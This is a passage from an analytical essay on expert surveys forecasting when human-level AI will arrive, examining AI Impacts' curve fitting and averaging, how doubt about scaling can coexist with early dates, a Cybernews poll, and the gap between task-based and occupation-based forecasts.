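Opinions also vary widely around the average. Among respondents given the fixed-probabilities version in 2023, 15% put the 50% point in 2030 or earlier, and another 15% put it in 2073 or later. They all answered the same version, so the wording can't explain these differences.

The answers to the fixed-years version were just as scattered:

| HLMI within | 15th percentile | Median | Mean | 85th percentile |
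|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 0% | 10% | 18.3% | 50% |
| 20 years | 4% | 30% | 34.7% | 75% |
| 40 years | 10% | 50% | 54.6% | 95% |

At ten years, the mean probability is nearly twice the median because many respondents gave a low probability and a minority gave 50% or more. As a result, the combined curve reaches 10% after four years, sooner than the median respondent in either version expected. The widely quoted 10% chance of HLMI by 2027 therefore depends more on the forecasters who expect it soonest than the 50% year does.

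Some readers may miss this disagreement because AI Impacts' charts show a narrow band around the average. The band is a 95% *confidence interval*, which shows how much the average might have changed if a different random set of researchers had answered. It doesn't contain 95% of the respondents' forecasts. Adamczewski calculated a band that does, and it covered almost the entire chart. The confidence interval narrowed between 2022 and 2023, but Grace and colleagues point out that this happened because more people took part and doesn't mean their forecasts converged.

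Researchers may not realise how much their forecasts differ. In 2023 AI Impacts asked 671 of them how far their views on the timing of HLMI differed from those of a typical colleague. Of these, 44% answered "not much" and only 10% answered "a lot". Those answers are hard to reconcile with the forecasts, in which one researcher in seven gives HLMI even odds within seven years and another one in seven puts even odds at least 50 years away.

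Adamczewski recommends quoting at least two points from the curve instead of reducing the results to a single year. For HLMI in 2023, that would mean a 20% chance by 2031 and an 80% chance by 2110. The first date is 16 years before the familiar 2047 and the second is 63 years after it, so a reader given only 2047 can't tell how far the forecast extends beyond it.

### Criticism of the fitting and averaging

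Adamczewski also objects to how AI Impacts fits its curves. A gamma distribution has two adjustable numbers, so it can generally pass exactly through two of a respondent's points but not all three. AI Impacts did not explain why it chose the gamma over other distributions. Respondents never saw their fitted curves, so they could not object to a bad one.

His second complaint is that AI Impacts chose the closest curve by squared error, the sum of (*p* − *p̂*)² over the three points, where *p* is the respondent's probability and *p̂* is the curve's. This treats a ten-point error as equally serious anywhere on the scale, even though the difference between 90% and near-certainty is much bigger than the difference between 50% and 60%. One respondent gave a milestone a 90% chance within 150years, and the fitted curve gave it 99.98%, which turned odds of nine to one into odds of several thousand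 to one.

Adamczewski thinks a measure called log loss is more suitable because it heavily penalises such errors near 0% and 100%. Log loss is −Σ[*p* log *p̂* + (1 − *p*) log(1 − *p̂*)], where the sum is over the three points. He estimates that squared error produced extremely poor fits for more than 15% of the responses. When the gamma curve fit badly, it usually matched two points and missed the third, which was always the 10% or 90% point.

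Errors on this scale hardly change the combined forecast. Adamczewski repeated the analysis with log loss, with other standard distributions, and with flexible curves of his own design that pass through all three points, and got nearly the same result. He says he doesn't fully understand why, though he notes that most of the original fits were acceptable. The size of the errors also helps to explain it. If 15% of the curves were wrong by ten percentage points, all in the same direction, the average would be wrong by 1.5 points, which would shift the date by a year or two.

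The method of averaging matters more. AI Impacts averages respondents' probabilities for each year, so no single respondent out of 1,714 can change the result for any year by more than about 0.06 percentage points. The most obvious alternative, taking the mean of everyone's 50% years, would be useless. In the 2023 fixed-probabilities version, a few gigantic answers raised that mean to 1,310 years.

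The drawback of this protection is that the method also gives little weight to the difference between doubtful and extremely doubtful forecasts. If one person gives a 10% chance and another gives 1%, their average is 5.5%. If the second person gives 0.1% instead, the average falls only to 5.05%. Some forecasters prefer the *geometric mean of odds*, which multiplies people's odds together and takes a root. With this method, the combined forecast in the same example falls from 3.2% to 1%.

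Adamczewski couldn't use that method directly because many of the curves had values indistinguishable from 0% or 100%, and a single such value can force the combined answer to the same extreme. When he capped the extreme values, he found that AI Impacts' simple average gave roughly the same results as the geometric method with every probability below 10% raised to 10% and every one above 90% lowered to 90%. People who were nearly certain that HLMI would or would not arrive by a given date therefore had less influence than they would have had under the geometric method.

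Adamczewski eventually chose the median curve, which takes the middle respondent's probability for each year. For HLMI in 2023, this gives a 50% year very similar to AI Impacts' 2047, but the rest of the curve changes. It starts below the average, because a bold minority no longer raises the early probabilities, and later rises above it, because a very sceptical minority no longer pulls the probabilities down. He has little confidence that the median is better, and considers the simple average a reasonable option. His headline date of 2073 is much later than 2047 mainly because he also includes answers about the full automation of labor.

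The median curve gives a similar result for 2023, which makes it less likely that the forecast of 2047 came only from a minority of respondents who gave very early dates, since such a minority affects the median far less. Finding out what caused the change from 2022 would require comparing the median curves from both years.

AI Impacts published the reanalysis on its website, and Adamczewski reports that the group plans to use his code for future surveys. If it did so for the 2024 round, 2042 and 2047 may come from slightly different calculations. His tests suggest that new curves would make little difference to the comparison, and that even switching to the median would not change the 50% year much.

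Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, answers broader objections in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. She says the group tests its questions by having people talk through their reasoning as they answer, and keeps several wordings because the wording affects the answers. She accepts that the forecasts are "rough estimates" and that there is little reason to consider them highly reliable. But she argues that governments and companies have to act on some guess about the future, and that the guesses of many well-informed people are often better than those of whoever is in charge.

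Grace also concedes that respondents differ so widely that each must be fairly inaccurate on average, but adds that their combined judgement could still be good. Combining guesses helps when individual errors cancel out, but even a larger sample would not correct an error that respondents share, for instance because they have all watched the same impressive or disappointing demonstrations.

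## Whether one person can hold both views

Because AI Impacts averages its respondents' forecasts, the doubt about scaling and the earlier dates could come from different people. But a single researcher might also hold both views. Suppose she thinks scaling is unlikely to lead to AGI, yet gives AGI an even chance of arriving by 2042, the 50% year that Portfolio reports. These views are consistent only if she also thinks researchers have a fair chance of making another method work by then. How high that chance must be depends on how strongly she doubts scaling and how soon she expects AGI.

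### Splitting a forecast in two

Either scaling is enough for AGI or it isn't. Call her probability that it is enough *p*. If it is, AGI has some chance of arriving by year *t*, written S(*t*). If it isn't, somebody has to find a new idea and turn it into a working system, and N(*t*) is the chance that this happens by year *t*. Her overall forecast, P(*t*), is the average of the two chances, weighted by how likely she thinks each case is:

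P(*t*) = *p* S(*t*) + (1 − *p*) N(*t*)

Neither the AAAI nor AI Impacts asked respondents for *p*, S or N, so all the values for them in this section are illustrative.

A reasonable reading of "unlikely" is *p* = 0.2. She also thinks that if scaling is enough, it will very probably have produced AGI by 2042, so S(2042) = 0.9. The scaling route then contributes 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18 to her forecast. To reach 0.5, she needs another 0.32 from the case in which scaling falls short. That case has a probability of 0.8, so N(2042), the chance that another method will have produced AGI by 2042 if scaling falls short, must be 0.32 / 0.8 = 0.40. She can still think that an alternative will probably take longer.

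Scaling might be enough in principle, but another method might still produce AGI first. S(*t*) covers that possibility because it is the chance of AGI by any route in a world where scaling would work. She might also think that scaling would work only with more electricity than the world can generate this century. She could then say that scaling is enough and give a low S(2042), or say that it isn't and use a lower *p*, and her total should be the same either way.

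N(*t*) is hard to judge because she has to imagine a world in which scaling has fallen short. Investors who had spent hundreds of billions of dollars on it might cut their budgets, which would slow the search for alternatives. Or companies might move their best researchers from enlarging models to looking for new ideas, which they could test on the computers they already owned. Someone who thinks the money would disappear should give a lower N(*t*) than someone who thinks it would be redirected.

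### How much the alternative has to contribute

She may have no settled view about S. But S can't exceed 1, so the scaling route can never contribute more than *p*. The rest of her forecast has to come from the alternative, which gives a minimum for N:

N(*t*) ≥ (P(*t*) − *p*) / (1 − *p*)

The table applies this to five degrees of doubt about scaling.

| Chance that scaling is enough (*p*) | Minimum N for a 10% chance of AGI | Minimum N for a 50% chance | Minimum N for a 90% chance |
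|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 47% | 89% |
| 10% | 0% | 44% | 89% |
| 20% | 0% | 37.5% | 87.5% |
| 30% | 0% | 29% | 86% |
| 45% | 0% | 9% | 82% |

A researcher can doubt scaling and still give an early date for a 10% chance of AGI. Someone who gives scaling a 20% chance of ever succeeding (*p* = 0.2), and a 50% chance of succeeding by 2027 if it ever does, can accept AI Impacts' 10% chance by 2027 without expecting any help from new ideas. But someone who doubts scaling and gives AGI a 90% chance by some date must be nearly certain that an alternative will succeed by then if scaling doesn't.

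The bottom row matters because American intelligence agencies would still call a 45% chance "unlikely". A respondent who used the word that way could give AGI an even chance by 2042 while giving the alternatives as little as a 9% chance. A respondent who meant 5% would have to give them at least 47%. The AAAI's doubters may therefore range from people who could accept AI Impacts' date with very little confidence in new ideas to people who would need a lot of it.

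A low *p* never strictly contradicts an early date, since N can be anything up to 100%. The formula does rule out some combinations of a high *p* and a late date. Someone who thinks scaling has an 80% chance of being enough, and a 90% chance of producing AGI by 2035 if it is, must give AGI at least a 72% chance by 2035 to be consistent.

### Why an early date is harder to combine with doubt

Suppose that at the end of 2026 our researcher gives AGI a 50% chance by the end of 2030. With *p* = 0.2, N(2030) must be at least 37.5%, about the same as the 40% she needed for 2042. But researchers have only four years to find the new idea and use it to build AGI.

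One way to compare such claims is to convert N into a constant yearly chance of success, *h*. The chance of success within *n* years is then 1 − (1 − *h*)ⁿ. The first two rows below use *p* = 0.2 and S = 0.9.

| Date of forecast | 50% date | Years left | N required | Chance per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 45 | 40% | 1.1% |
| End of 2024 | 2042 | 18 | 40% | 2.8% |
| End of 2026 | End of 2030 | 4 | At least 37.5% | At least 11% |

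A doubter who moved from AI Impacts' 2016 date to its 2024 date would have to think success in any given year about two and a half times as likely as she had before. To move her date to 2030, she would have to raise that estimate about fourfold again, to 11% per year. Even that figure is low, because it assumes that scaling is certain to succeed by 2030 if it can succeed at all. If she gave it only an even chance of being that fast, N(2030) would have to be 50%, or about 16% per year.

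A constant yearly chance also leaves out the time between having an idea and building something with it. Google researchers published the transformer, the network design behind ChatGPT, in 2017, and ChatGPT came out five years later. If the missing idea took as long to develop, somebody would have to publish it by 2037 for AGI to arrive in 2042, or to have published it by the end of 2025 for AGI to arrive by the end of 2030. So a person who doubts scaling and still expects AGI by 2030 must think either that the key idea already exists or that it will be developed much faster than the transformer was.

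### How the forecast can move while the doubt stays put

The chance that scaling is enough is only one of three numbers in the formula, so P can rise while *p* stays the same. Imagine that our researcher put *p* at 0.2 in 2016 and hasn't changed her mind since. In 2016 she gave S(2042) as 0.5 and N(2042) as 0.25:

P(2042) = 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.30

By 2024 companies had bought far more computing power than she expected. She still doubts that scaling is enough, but thinks that if it is, the result will come sooner, so she raises S(2042) to 0.9. Many more people are also working on AI with much more money, so she raises N(2042) to 0.40:

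P(2042) = 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.40 = 0.50

Her forecast for 2042 rose from 30% to 50%, though she would have answered the AAAI's question the same way in both years. Of the 20-point increase, eight points come from faster scaling and twelve from better prospects for the alternative. Even if she had lost some confidence in scaling and put *p* at 0.1 in 2024, her forecast would still reach 50% with N(2042) at about 0.46.

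If a doubter's *p* stays at 0.2, faster scaling can add at most 20 percentage points to P, by raising S from zero to 1. If her forecast for a given year rises by more than that, she must have become more optimistic about the alternative.

Progress in language models can lead a researcher to expect AGI sooner even if she doesn't think language models will ever be enough to reach it. In 2016 she might have thought AGI needed five new ideas, one of them a way for machines to use ordinary language. After trying ChatGPT, she might think it needs only four more, and move her forecast earlier.

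### A majority of doubters is not an average doubt

The AAAI's 76% counts people, so it doesn't give their average value of *p*. Suppose that out of 100 researchers, 76 put *p* at 0.15 and the other 24 put it at 0.75. The average is:

0.76 × 0.15 + 0.24 × 0.75 = 0.29

The 24 enthusiasts raise the group's average *p*, so the group can reach a given forecast with a lower N than a single doubter would need. Suppose all 100 researchers agree that S(2042) is 0.9, and their forecasts for 2042 average 50%. With an average *p* of 0.29, N(2042) has to be only about 0.33, compared with 0.40 for a person who also forecasts 50% but whose own *p* is 0.2.

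In this example, each of the 76 doubters gives AGI a 42% chance by 2042, and each of the 24 enthusiasts gives it 76%. The doubters' own 50% year would be later than 2042. In the fixed-years answers of 2023, the average probability of HLMI rose by about one percentage point per year, and at that rate the doubters would reach 50% in about 2050. So the typical doubter needn't accept AI Impacts' date, though in this example her own is only about eight years later. A group can have a large majority who doubt scaling and a 50% year of 2042 even when none of its members both doubts scaling and puts the 50% year at 2042.

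### Researchers who answered both questions

Examples of hypothetical researchers can only show that the two views are compatible. Finding out whether real researchers hold both requires surveying the same people about each, as Cybernews did in October 2026.

Cybernews is a commercial outlet that publishes VPN and antivirus reviews, shopping deals and partner content alongside its articles. It held the poll online. All 103 participants had published or contributed to papers on AI and machine learning, some of them preprints not yet peer-reviewed. Playtech reports that 45 came from Europe, 27 from Asia and 22 from North America. Neither Playtech nor Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* explains how Cybernews found the participants, how many people it invited or exactly how it worded the questions. The poll is therefore weak evidence about AI researchers in general, but it can still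 show that some hold both views.

Cybernews defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks outside its original training. Of the 103 researchers, 23 thought AGI already existed, 25 expected it within two years, and 20 expected it in three to five years. Four thought it impossible. Fifty-four said AGI would take a fundamental breakthrough, 27 said current methods might be enough, and 20 said they were enough.

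Of the 103 people, 68 said AGI existed or would arrive within five years, and 54 said it required a breakthrough. Those counts add up to 122, so at least 19 people gave both answers.

However, the 68 include the 23 who thought AGI existed already. If one of them also said that AGI needs a breakthrough, she may have meant that the breakthrough had already happened, or she may have misread a question. Either way, she isn't an example of someone who expects a future breakthrough soon. Without those 23, only 45 people expected AGI within five years, and 45 plus 54 is less than 103, so the two groups need not overlap.

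The three cases in the next table all match the published totals.

| View on timing | People | Said "breakthrough": case A | Case B | Case C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI exists already | 23 | 0 | 19 | 0 |
| AGI within five years | 45 | 19 | 0 | 45 |
| Later, never or no date | 35 | 35 | 35 | 9 |
| Total | 103 | 54 | 54 | 54 |

At least 19 people in the poll must have said that AGI needs a fundamental breakthrough while also saying either that it already exists or that they expect it within five years. They could all be among the 45 who expect AGI within five years, or they could all be among the 23 who believe it already exists, though that would be a strange result. So the poll contains a fair number of people who expect a breakthrough soon, a fair number whose answers are hard to make sense of, or some of each.

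The first possibility seems more likely, because people who think AGI exists have an obvious reason to say that current methods are enough. Only a cross-tabulation of each participant's answers to the two questions would settle it, and Cybernews must have those answers.

Participants were more doubtful about artificial superintelligence, a system that would far surpass the best human experts in many fields. According to Alliancy, 69.6% thought it would require a breakthrough. The percentages for this question fit 102 respondents, which would make that 71 people. Only 13 people thought superintelligence would take more than 25 years, so at least 58 of the 71 must have given some other answer, such as an earlier date, "never" or no date.

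A similar calculation for the NLP Community Metasurvey shows that at least 56% of respondents rejected the strong claim about scaling and also thought AI could plausibly transform society this century, assuming everyone took a side on both statements. But neither statement is about when AGI will arrive.

### What researchers thought had driven progress

In 2023, AI Impacts asked its respondents what had caused AI progress so far, though it has not asked them whether scaling will be enough. Grace and colleagues named five inputs: researchers' effort, the falling cost of computation, work on larger and more available training datasets, funding, and progress in algorithms. For each one, respondents estimated how much slower AI would have advanced over the past decade if there had been only half as much of that input.

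For computation, AI Impacts asked respondents to imagine that costs had fallen half as far on a logarithmic scale. If the price of a calculation had dropped a hundredfold over the period, for example, they would imagine a tenfold drop.

Respondents thought this change would have slowed progress the most, and that halving researchers' effort or progress in algorithms would have slowed it the least. But the estimates were fairly close together, and respondents thought all five inputs had contributed substantially. Grace and colleagues conclude that the answers go against the common story that cheap computing is the dominant cause of progress in AI.

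This suggests how a researcher could reach both views. If she forecasts AGI by assuming that the field will keep advancing at its recent pace, she is extending all five trends, including the steady supply of better algorithms. She can then expect AGI fairly soon and still say that more computing power, more data and larger models would not be enough by themselves. She may see future improvements in algorithms as more of the same work researchers have done for the past ten years, rather than as breakthroughs.

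We can't tell from the answers how many respondents reason this way. Views on each input varied widely, and unexpectedly many people answered 0% or 100%, meaning that halving the input would have made no difference or stopped progress entirely. Grace and colleagues suspect that some of them misunderstood the question. The estimates also don't divide past progress into separate shares, because cheaper computing lets researchers test more algorithms and funding pays for both. Finally, steady improvement over a decade is poor evidence about a problem that needs a different kind of idea.

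### Whether anyone can forecast a breakthrough

Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, is trying to build AGI but thinks current methods may not be enough. Fortune (2026) quotes him as saying that "maybe we need one or two more breakthroughs before we'll get to AGI". He named several gaps, including learning from a few examples, continuous learning, long-term memory, and reasoning and planning. He sets a high standard for AGI, a system with every cognitive capability that people have, including the creativity of the greatest scientists and artists.

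Hassabis's list overlaps heavily with the AAAI panel's. A sceptic about timing, such as Kristian Kersting, could agree with someone who expects AGI soon that something is missing, and disagree only about how quickly research can fill the gaps.

Sceptics can object that nobody knows how to estimate this. A company can predict when a data centre will open because it has built others and knows the steps, but it can't predict when someone will have a new idea. Basic research often takes decades to produce anything useful, and the most promising direction may be one that few people are funding. On this view, N(2042) = 0.40 is a guess stated too precisely, and a researcher who doubts scaling has no good reason to give any particular year.

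One reply is that a forecast in probabilities doesn't need a schedule. We can't say when the next large earthquake will hit a city, but we can estimate the chance of one in the next 30 years from how often they have happened. Suppose that breakthroughs of the necessary size arrive at random, at a steady average rate. The chance of getting at least one in *n* years at an average rate of *r* per year is 1 − e^(−*rn*), and the chance of getting at least two is 1 − e^(−*rn*)(1 + *rn*). Two invented rates give these results:

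| Average rate | Breakthroughs needed | Chance within 4 years | Chance within 18 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| One every 12 years | 1 | 28% | 78% |
| One every 12 years | 2 | 4% | 44% |
| One every 30 years | 1 | 12% | 45% |
| One every 30 years | 2 | 1% | 12% |

Our researcher needed N to be 40% over 18 years for the 2042 forecast. Three of the four cases meet this, including the one where breakthroughs are rare but one is enough. For the 2030 forecast, she needed N to be at least 37.5% over four years, and none of the four cases comes close. The difference between needing one breakthrough and needing two, which Hassabis mentions, matters a great deal over four years.

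This reply only partly succeeds. Seismologists have long records of earthquakes, but AI has had few breakthroughs of this kind, and researchers disagree about which developments count. The estimated rate is high if they include every important new network design, and low if they include only the invention of neural networks and their revival in the 2010s. Nor can anyone be sure that only one or two breakthroughs are missing. But if breakthroughs can't be forecast, a sceptic has no better basis for being confident that AGI is 50 years away than that it is close. She should spread her probability over many years, including some in the near future.

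Another reply is that the rate has gone up because far more people and money now go into AI. The 2023 answers about inputs support this only modestly. Respondents thought that a smaller fall in the cost of computing would have slowed progress more than halving researchers' effort would have. If they were right, doubling the number of researchers may produce much less than twice as many discoveries.

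Researchers may also already be working on the ideas they need. In 2023, respondents to Grace and colleagues' survey collectively gave at least a 50% chance that within ten years AI would beat novices at half of a set of Atari games after 20 minutes of play. Grace and colleagues count this as substantial progress in learning from little data, one of the gaps on Hassabis's list. The question didn't specify a method, so some respondents may have expected larger models to achieve this, and others may have expected a new technique to.

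The most ambitious reply is that AI itself will help find what is missing. The 25 researchers Field and colleagues interviewed in August and September 2025 agreed that AI might eventually improve itself repeatedly, though they disagreed about when. Twenty of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. In the Cybernews poll, 27 of 103 people thought AI could already speed up its own development with little human help, and another 22 expected this within two years.

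In 2023, AI Impacts' respondents expected much slower progress. They gave AI an even chance of being able to replicate a high-quality machine learning paper within 12 years, and of being able to research and write one within 19 years. That second date is 2042, only five years before their 50% year for HLMI. If they were right, AI that does research by itself would come too late to explain most of the probability that HLMI arrives before 2047. AI that assists human researchers could still make a difference much earlier.

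Help like this is now common. Walsh repeats a report that AI wrote 80% of the code behind Claude, Anthropic's language model. But writing code is only part of research. If coding takes half of a researcher's time and AI eliminates that time entirely, she works at most twice as fast, and she still has to think of the right experiment.

If research on alternatives went even twice as fast from the end of 2024, their chance of success by 2042 would rise from 40% to 64%, and our researcher's forecast for AGI by that year would rise from 50% to 69% with no change in her opinion of scaling. The same doubling would raise her forecast for 2030 much less. At twice the 2.8% yearly rate, the alternative would have about a 20% chance of success in four years, and she needs 37.5% to give AGI an even chance by the end of 2030 while doubting scaling as much as she does. To reach that, research would have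 to go about four times as fast, starting immediately.

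## How the definition of human-level AI moves the date

The calculations for a single researcher assumed that she meant the same thing by AGI in both answers, but real respondents may not have. The AAAI's report gives no definition of AGI, while AI Impacts asked about HLMI. Someone who reserves the name AGI for a machine as creative as Einstein could doubt that scaling will produce one and still expect machines to do most office work by 2035. If many respondents think like this, the two surveys are about different events and their results don't conflict.

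### What each survey counted as human-level AI

AI Impacts asks about two targets: high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which covers every task, and full automation of labor (FAOL), which covers every occupation. Both require "unaided" machines, so a person working with an AI assistant doesn't count. Both also exclude anything for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury.

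Müller and Bostrom coined the name HLMI, which AI Impacts later used, for a survey of four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013. In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), they defined it as a machine that can "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". When the Forecasting Research Institute asked its expert panel about AGI in April and May 2026, it defined AGI as AI that is better than a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation.

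| Target | Work covered | Physical work | Compared with | Cost | What has to happen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI (AI Impacts) | Every task | Included | Human workers | Must be cheaper | It becomes feasible |
| FAOL (AI Impacts) | Every occupation | Included | Human workers | Must be cheaper | It becomes feasible |
| HLMI (Müller and Bostrom) | Most professions | Included, with exceptions allowed | A typical human | No condition | Such a machine exists |
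| AGI (Forecasting Research Institute) | Every mainly non-physical occupation | Mostly left out | A professional at the 90th percentile | None reported | Most panelists agree that it exists |
| AGI (Cybernews) | A wide range of intellectual tasks, some outside the system's training | Left out | A well-trained person | None reported | Such a system exists |

The Cybernews definition is the easiest of the recent ones to meet. A system could qualify by managing a wide range of intellectual tasks, even if it failed at many others and could not fix a boiler. HLMI also requires machines to fix boilers, and to do it for less than a plumber charges.

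Requiring "every" task rather than "almost every" task can move the date by decades, because the stricter definition isn't met until machines can do the last task. Suppose machines could do 99% of tasks by 2040 but could not look after premature babies until 2080. HLMI as AI Impacts defines it would arrive in 2080. Under the definition in Zhang and colleagues' 2019 survey, which was every or almost every task, it could arrive in 2040.

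Even a careful definition leaves room for interpretation. Müller and Bostrom avoided the phrase "human-level" because they found it elusive and thought some experts would object to it, but one expert still replied that he or she could not say what a "typical human" was. Müller and Bostrom later thought they should have explained "most" as well, since it could mean most kinds of profession or the professions in which most people work. If 60% of workers were in 100 large professions and the rest in 900 small ones, a machine that mastered only the 100 large ones would meet the second standard but fall far short of the first.

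The two surveys also used the same name, HLMI, for different targets. Müller and Bostrom's respondents gave a median year of 2040 for a 50% chance of HLMI, and AI Impacts' respondents gave 2042 in December 2024. The second target was much harder, so the similar dates don't mean that expectations hardly changed in over a decade.

### How much a harder target should delay the forecast

Müller and Bostrom also describe an earlier survey by Seth Baum, Ben Goertzel and Ted Goertzel of 21 participants at a 2009 conference on AGI. The participants gave AI a 50% chance of passing a school exam for nine-year-olds by 2030, passing the Turing test (in which a machine has to pass for a human in conversation) by 2040, and doing research worthy of a Nobel Prize by 2045.

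The order makes sense, and the same group gave every forecast, so the differences come from the targets. The whole range from primary school to the Nobel Prize covers only 15 years. There were too few respondents for the exact years to mean much, but the example gives a rough idea of how much a definition might move a forecast when people consider an easy target and a hard one together.

Comparisons between surveys are harder to interpret. In AI Impacts' 2016 survey, the 50% year for HLMI was 2061, 21 years later than Müller and Bostrom's date for their easier definition. Some of that gap probably comes from the definition. But 72 of Müller and Bostrom's 170 responses came from people at conferences on AGI, whose median was 2040, while the median among the most-cited AI authors was 2050. Müller and Bostrom also took the median of the years respondents gave for a 50% chance, whereas AI Impacts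 averaged its respondents' probability curves.

### Every task or every occupation

Each round of the AI Impacts survey asks about both tasks and occupations, which tests the effect of wording much better than comparing different surveys does. The answers to the two questions differ greatly. Grace and colleagues give the dates for the first three surveys, and Portfolio gives those for the 2024 survey.

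| Survey | 50% year for every task (HLMI) | 50% year for every occupation (FAOL) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

The gap is odd because occupations consist of tasks. A nurse takes blood, changes dressings, reassures patients and decides when to call a doctor. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can do the nurse's job. Somebody also has to decide what to do next and coordinate the work, but that is a task too, so HLMI covers it.

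So once HLMI has arrived, FAOL should have arrived too, or be very close. If anything, FAOL should come first, because its definition only requires that machines "could be built" for each occupation. The chance of FAOL by any given year should therefore be at least about as high as the chance of HLMI, but respondents collectively put it far lower.

This isn't a product of the way AI Impacts fits and averages its curves. Adamczewski lists the answers that people typed into the 2023 survey, and the gap is already there:

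| Question | Median answer for HLMI | Median answer for FAOL |
|---|---|---|
| Years until a 10% chance | 5 | 40 |
| Years until a 50% chance | 20 | 70 |
| Years until a 90% chance | 50 | 100 |
| Chance within 10 years | 10% | 0% |
| Chance within 20 years | 30% | 2% |
| Chance within 40 years (HLMI) or 50 years (FAOL) | 50% | 10% |

The median respondent thought it would take 20 years to reach a 50% chance of HLMI, but 40 years to reach even a 10% chance of FAOL. In the last row, respondents gave FAOL a much lower chance than HLMI, even though the forecast period for FAOL was ten years longer.

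*AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* explains that some participants received the question about HLMI and others the question about FAOL. In 2023, 1,714 people answered the first and 774 the second. No respondent had to compare the two dates, so we don't know how they would have explained the gap of decades between them.

Using separate groups makes the test stronger in one respect. AI Impacts assigned the questions at random, so the groups should have had similar opinions on average. AI Impacts also reports that 96% of those who saw a typical question answered it. The mean probability of arrival within 20 years was 34.7% for HLMI and 12.3% for FAOL. Chance can't explain this 22-point gap, because the margin of error for groups of this size is about six points. Something about the questions must have caused most of the difference.

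### What might explain the gap

Grace and colleagues write that they "do not know" what accounts for the gap. If HLMI and FAOL are the same event, they say, the gap is a *framing effect*, a change in people's answers caused by how a question is asked. But respondents may have seen less connection between tasks and occupations than the definitions imply. The word "task" may make them think of something short and well defined, such as translating a page or reading an X-ray, while "occupation" may make them think of a person responsible for a ward full of patients for 30 years.

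Besides the different definitions, Grace and colleagues point out that only the people asked about HLMI had to assume that science would continue without major disruption, so those asked about FAOL could allow for wars and other disasters.

That can't be the main reason. Suppose the two targets were the same event and any disaster would prevent it completely. Respondents would then have to put the chance of a disaster within 20 years at about 65% to lower their forecast for that period from 34.7% to 12.3%. If a disaster would only delay automation, they would have to put the chance even higher.

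The order of the questions is a more promising explanation. Before the FAOL question, respondents forecast when machines would be able to replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. They then named an occupation they thought would be among the last to be automated and estimated when that would happen. So when they reached the FAOL question, they had just been thinking about one of the hardest jobs to automate. No such questions preceded the HLMI question, so respondents could easily have pictured typical tasks instead of the most difficult ones.

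Thinking of particular jobs also makes it clearer how hard it is to automate all jobs. If five difficult occupations each have an independent 80% chance of being automatable by 2050, the chance that all five will be is only 33% (0.8⁵), though someone who considers the question as a whole might well say 80%.

AI Impacts could test this by giving a random half of the FAOL group the final question without the preliminary ones. If their dates came close to those for HLMI, the order of the questions would be responsible. If the gap remained, people probably do think about jobs and tasks differently. According to Portfolio, the 2024 survey still describes the size of the gap as unclear and says that differences in definitions and wording may contribute.

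Another explanation is that people read FAOL as a forecast about the economy. Employers often take decades to adopt a new machine, and laws and unions can slow them down further. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* misreads FAOL this way when it states that FAOL "requires not just capability but also economic deployment". AI Impacts tells respondents to "think feasibility, not adoption" for both targets. But if forecasting specialists can misread the question, some respondents may have done so too, since "full automation of labor" sounds like something that happens in workplaces.

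### Which date people quote

Adamczewski thinks HLMI and FAOL are close enough to treat as two versions of one question. His reanalysis of the 2023 answers weights them equally and produces a 20% chance by 2048, a 50% chance by 2073 and an 80% chance by 2103.

He has a practical reason for combining them. Of 20 articles he checked that cited the 2023 survey, six gave only the date for HLMI, one gave the dates for both HLMI and FAOL, and the rest gave neither. The sample is small, but the pattern matches the press coverage of AI Impacts' surveys, in which 2047 became the familiar number. The impression that researchers expect human-level AI by the middle of the century depends partly on which of the two results writers report.

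If respondents had two different events in mind, the combined date of 2073 is a forecast of neither. Adamczewski accepts that people could reasonably object to combining the two sets of answers, and that some would say expert opinion is "undefined or unstable". He replies that AI Impacts already combines answers to the fixed-years and fixed-probabilities versions of its questions, which also produce very different dates.

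The FAOL answers are also more divided. When Adamczewski plotted the probabilities that respondents' curves gave for 2080 and 2100, he found large clusters near zero and near 100%. He did not find such a sharp split for HLMI. The averaged FAOL curve may therefore represent few respondents' views. It reaches 20% in 2051 but doesn't reach 80% until 2843, because so many people gave very distant dates.

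Forecasts have moved earlier since 2022 with both wordings, but the claim that they have done so ever since 2016 fits only HLMI. The 50% year for FAOL moved later by 28 years between 2016 and 2022, while the date for HLMI hardly moved. The FAOL year then came forward by 48 years between 2022 and 2023, and Grace and colleagues found that a change this large would arise by chance only about once in 200 times. It came forward by another 18 years in the 2024 survey.

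### Asking when experts will agree that AGI exists

Because there is no agreed test for AGI, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panelists to forecast what the panel would decide. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming they do, the median year was 2050 for the experts and 2047 for a group of superforecasters, people with an unusually good record in forecasting tournaments.

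The 2050 date is close to AI Impacts' 50% years but isn't comparable with them, because it leaves out the 20% chance that the panel doesn't agree by 2100. If there is an 80% chance of agreement by then, and half of that falls before 2050, the chance by 2050 is only 40%. If the other half is spread evenly between 2050 and 2100, the chance reaches 50% in about 2062. That year would be somewhat earlier if the experts think agreement is more likely soon after 2050 than near the end of the century. These figures are approximate because they combine medians from two questions.

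Asking when a panel of experts will agree that AGI exists makes a forecast easier to score, because votes can be counted even if experts are still arguing about what AGI is. But a panelist then has to forecast her colleagues' judgment as well as the technology. If she expects machines to meet the definition in 2040 but thinks most of the panel won't agree that they have until 2050, she should answer 2050. If she thinks most of the panel will agree before machines meet the definition, she should give a date earlier than 2040.

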